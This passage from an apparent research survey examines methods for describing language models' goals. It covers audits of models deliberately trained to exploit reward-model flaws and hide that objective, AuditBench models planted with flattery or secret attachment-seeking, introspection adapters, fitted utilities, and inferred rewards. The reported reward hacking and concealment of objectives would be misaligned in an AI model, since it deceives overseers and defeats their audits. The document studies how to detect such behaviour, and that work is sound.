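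But the experiments changed only the player's plan for reaching its goal, since Bush and colleagues counted an intervention as successful if the player took the longer way and still solved the level. The player's goal might be to have all the boxes on their targets, as we naturally assume, or it might be to end the level, which happens at the same moment. To tell these apart, researchers could add a square that ends the level as soon as the player steps on it. This would separate the two possible goals in Sokoban, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. They could then also look at where in the network the routes begin and whether that changes too.

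### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

Nobody knows in advance the right description of a language model's goals, so it is hard to tell whether a method has found it. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, avoided this problem by giving a model a known objective. They trained it to exploit flaws in reward models, the networks that score answers during post-training, and to conceal that it was doing so. The flaws were invented, and one was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Teams of researchers who didn't know the objective then tried to discover it.

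*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. Between them, the teams could test the model's behaviour, examine its internal activity and search its training data, but their access differed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team that had none failed.

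This was a fair test in one sense, because developers have their own training data. But Marks and colleagues had created the objective partly by training the model on documents that describe the flaws in reward models, so a team that found these documents had found something close to a written answer. A developer can search an ordinary model's training data just as thoroughly and find no such document, because nobody chose the model's goals and wrote them down.

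In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to an automated investigator, a language model with similar tools. A single investigator found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. It tended to stick to an early idea, so the researchers ran many investigators at once and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent. The most important tools were again a search of the training data and methods for reading the audited model's internal activity.

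Marks and colleagues may have only taught their model a long list of odd habits. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, using a new version of the model built from Meta's Llama 3.3. The new model read documents about all the flaws in the reward models, but its later training rewarded it for exploiting only some of them. It then exploited the others too. We would expect this if the model had a general goal of pleasing reward models and used what it had read to pursue that goal. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring answers did not generalise in this way, although the answers exploited the same flaws.

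After being trained not to confess its objective, the model almost never revealed it, even when the researchers got it to continue a conversation as the user instead of the assistant, a method that had sometimes worked on the original model. But inside the network they found one feature, a recurring pattern of activity, that appeared when the model added a country's population in brackets, used pointless decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote. It also appeared when the model read the documents about reward models. The feature might connect these habits, but it also responds to chemistry and other technical subjects, and the researchers don't know whether it would have helped an auditor who hadn't already been told the objective.

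Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained hundreds of models to have known peculiarities, then trained one small set of additional weights that made each of these models report its own. With these weights attached, the replicated model with the hidden objective reported 16 of its 52 habits, compared with 2 without them, but it never mentioned that it was trying to get high scores from reward models. Its answers listed some of its outputs but not the outcome they served, so they would not help anyone predict what the model would do on learning of a new flaw in reward models.

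Self-reports can also describe a secret objective that the model does not have. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked 22 yes-or-no questions of an ordinary Llama model, which nobody had given a secret objective. The model answered that it had one and that its training had taught it to conceal its motivations.

### From one hidden objective to fifty-six models

AuditBench provides 56 models for testing such methods, because a single model is a narrow test of any method. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or secretly encouraging users to become attached. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and then trained each model in one of two ways not to confess.

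An automated investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each target model and made ten guesses, and succeeded if one was right. It succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool used another language model to write many text openings for the target to complete, and raised the rate to 58.0 per cent. Tools for examining internal activity did worse on average, and one meant to make the target more honest lowered the rate to 22.3 per cent, partly because it made models confess to faults they didn't have.

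The results depended greatly on how the researchers had trained the target. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded with 51.3 per cent of the easiest group, which had learned from documents, but only 22.2 per cent of the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group is more like a future model with an unintended goal. They suspect that even the hardest group may be unusually easy to investigate, since training on one narrow behaviour leaves traces that researchers can learn to recognise.

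In one case, the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, read summaries that described a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and it concluded that the model was flattering the user. Several goals could explain the same behaviour. A better investigator might have identified the correct one, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was far from the strongest model available by the autumn of 2026.

The introspection adapters did slightly better than any other tool on these models, at 59 per cent. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a more striking success with three objectives, such as promoting an imaginary dessert brand, that were planted in models from two families. In every run, the internal feature ranked highest was the one for the planted objective. But the ranking came from comparing conversations in which the model was pursuing the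 objective with conversations in which it wasn't, and an auditor who already has both sets knows most of what there is to find.

Even a successful audit gives only part of the description. "It exploits flaws in reward models" names an outcome, and tests on flaws held out of training help rule out the explanation that the model merely has a list of habits. But even when the investigator guesses correctly, we don't know how the model would weigh high scores against anything else it pursues, or which inputs would make it stop seeking high scores. It is also unclear whether the description applies to the model or to a character it plays. The AuditBench models play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and the investigator always meets them in that role, so the behaviour could belong to the character and disappear when the model stops playing it.

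### Preferences from forced choices

A questionnaire can cover thousands of outcomes, rather than testing for one objective as an audit does. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asks language models to choose between outcomes and tests whether their choices fit a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the model tends to choose the outcome with the higher one. No utility function fits if a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The paper reports that preferences become more coherent as models become more capable, and argues that models are developing value systems of their own instead of repeating opinions from their training text.

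*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows why the mathematics fits language models so well. Economists often assume that someone chooses option i from a menu with probability

P(i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σ exp(uⱼ)

where u is the utility of each option and the sum runs over the whole menu. A language model uses the same formula to turn its raw scores for tokens into probabilities. If it must answer with a single token, "A" or "B", we can therefore read the scores as utilities. With scores of 3 for A and 1 for B, for example, it chooses A 88 per cent of the time.

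The paper also includes the right kind of test, which shows that its method can find a utility function when a model has one. It trains a model to follow a utility function with a known level of aversion to financial risk, repeats this with a second level, and recovers both levels from choices between investments that were not used in training.

The formula gives an answer even when the model has no preference about the outcomes. Any model has scores for "A" and "B", including a model that always prefers the letter A and ignores what the letters stand for. A pattern of choices counts as a preference about outcomes only if it persists under changes that don't affect the outcomes. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* itself found that models' choices depend on an option's position and on which other options are offered.

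*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when models recommend using a tool, asked models whether using a tool would be wise and also asked the reverse, for instance whether it would be unwise. Three Qwen models and GLM-4-32B mostly answered "no" to both. They answered "yes" to the first wording 15 to 20 per cent of the time, so they seemed to be against using tools. With the reversed wordings, "no" meant using the tool, and they seemed to favour it 75 to 90 per cent of the time. The models were biased towards answering "no", and a researcher who used only one wording would have mistaken this bias for an attitude to tools.

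In the same study, five rewordings that kept "yes" as the answer in favour of the tool hardly changed the overall pattern, which held for at least 15 of 16 models each time. However, the reversed questions show that a result can hold across five rewordings and still depend on the form of the question.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) let models answer "depends" or "equal" instead of choosing. Many models often did so, especially about concrete situations, so they had no clean ranking for a utility function to describe. How well their stated values matched their choices depended heavily on which answers the researchers allowed. Putting a model's own stated ranking into its instructions often made the match worse.

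*GYROval* (2026) summarises a dispute in which one group found that models' answers to surveys look almost random once we correct for the order and labels of the options, while another found them fairly consistent between multiple-choice and open questions. Consistency may well differ between models and between subjects.

Such a utility function, if it held up, would rank outcomes and measure the gaps between them, which audits mostly fail to do. But it would describe only answers to a questionnaire, where a model that picks "save the forest" over "receive a million dollars" outputs a letter and brings about neither outcome. The utilities are evidence about the model's goals only if they also predict what it does when it has tools and its actions have consequences. They also depend on what the model believes as well as what it wants. It might reject an outcome because it expects bad effects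 that the question didn't mention.

### Rewards inferred from a model's replies

Inverse reinforcement learning avoids questionnaires and starts from what a model does in ordinary use. Researchers have adapted it to language models by reversing the formula for the optimum of post-training. If we know the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to an answer, we can work back to its reward:

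r(x, y) = β · log[ π(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ] + c(x)

where π, p₀ and β are the trained model, the reference model and the strength of the penalty, as before, and c(x) is the same for every answer to the prompt x. In the earlier example, training raised the probability of a blunt answer from 10 to 45 per cent and so lowered that of an evasive one from 90 to 55. The logarithms of the two ratios are 1.50 and −0.49, a difference of about 2. With β at 0.5, the blunt answer's reward comes out higher by about 1, which is correct.

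*IR³* (2026) turns this into a practical method. It mixes one reply from the trained model with several from the reference model and trains a separate network to identify the trained model's reply. The network gives each reply a score, and the unknown c(x) cancels because all the replies answer the same prompt. The scores estimate the reward, and researchers can examine that estimate for signs that training rewarded the wrong things.

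*Insights from the Inverse* (2024) checks such estimates against a known reward, which the researchers chose themselves, as with the hidden objectives. They train a reward model to recognise toxic comments, use it to train a language model, infer a reward from the language model's text and compare the inferred reward with the original.

This is useful to an outsider who wants to know how a company trained its model. Its weakness as a way to find the model's goals is that even perfect success would recover only the training reward. A scheduling assistant that wants meetings to suit people and one that wants approval give the same replies to requests from the training office, so the method would infer the same reward for both. *IR³* acknowledges that several rewards can lead to the same behaviour.

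The equation also returns a reward for any two models, whether or not anyone used reinforcement learning to turn one into the other. If a company trained its model to copy 10,000 sample letters, we could compare the model with its earlier version and calculate a reward for writing like the samples. This reward would correctly describe how training changed the model's replies, but it would not be evidence that the model writes in order to achieve anything.

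The method could better describe a model's goals if researchers tested its predictions outside the training distribution. They could infer a reward from the assistant's replies to ordinary requests, use it to predict which meeting times the assistant will choose for colleagues abroad, and treat it as a description of a goal only if the predictions are correct. The reward would also need to depend on what happens to the people in the meeting, because a score for text ranks only outputs, and researchers would have to guess which outcomes the assistant favors.

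The table compares the five kinds of work against the six requirements for a description of a model's goals and the optional seventh, that the goal correspond to something inside the model.

| Requirement | Recovered algorithms | Sokoban plans | Hidden-objective audits | Fitted utilities | Inferred rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the system | Yes: the network | Yes: the playing network | Partly: often one assistant character | Partly: the model under one set of instructions | Partly: a trained model compared with a reference model |
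| State the inputs covered | Yes for clock arithmetic; partly for line breaks | Partly: includes some larger and unusual levels | Partly: includes flaws held back from training | Partly: new menus, but the form of the question matters | Partly: the prompts that researchers sampled |
| Rank outcomes | No | No: finds routes to one assumed outcome | Rarely: usually names a behaviour or a single objective | Yes, if the choices are consistent | No: scores replies |
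| Separate goals from beliefs and abilities | Not applicable | Partly: extra time reveals ability | Partly: known objective, but few tests of belief | No | No |
| Give reasons and exclude rivals | Reasons for the function; no goals to compare | Partly: excludes some accounts without planning | Partly: excludes a mere list of habits in one model | Partly: reversed wording exposes false preferences | No: several rewards fit |
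| State the failures | Yes for clock arithmetic; partly for line breaks | Partly: some channels unexplained | Rarely | Partly: effects of order and wording | Rarely |
| Find the goal inside the model (optional) | No goal to find | Plans, yes; the goal, not yet | Candidate features only | No | No |
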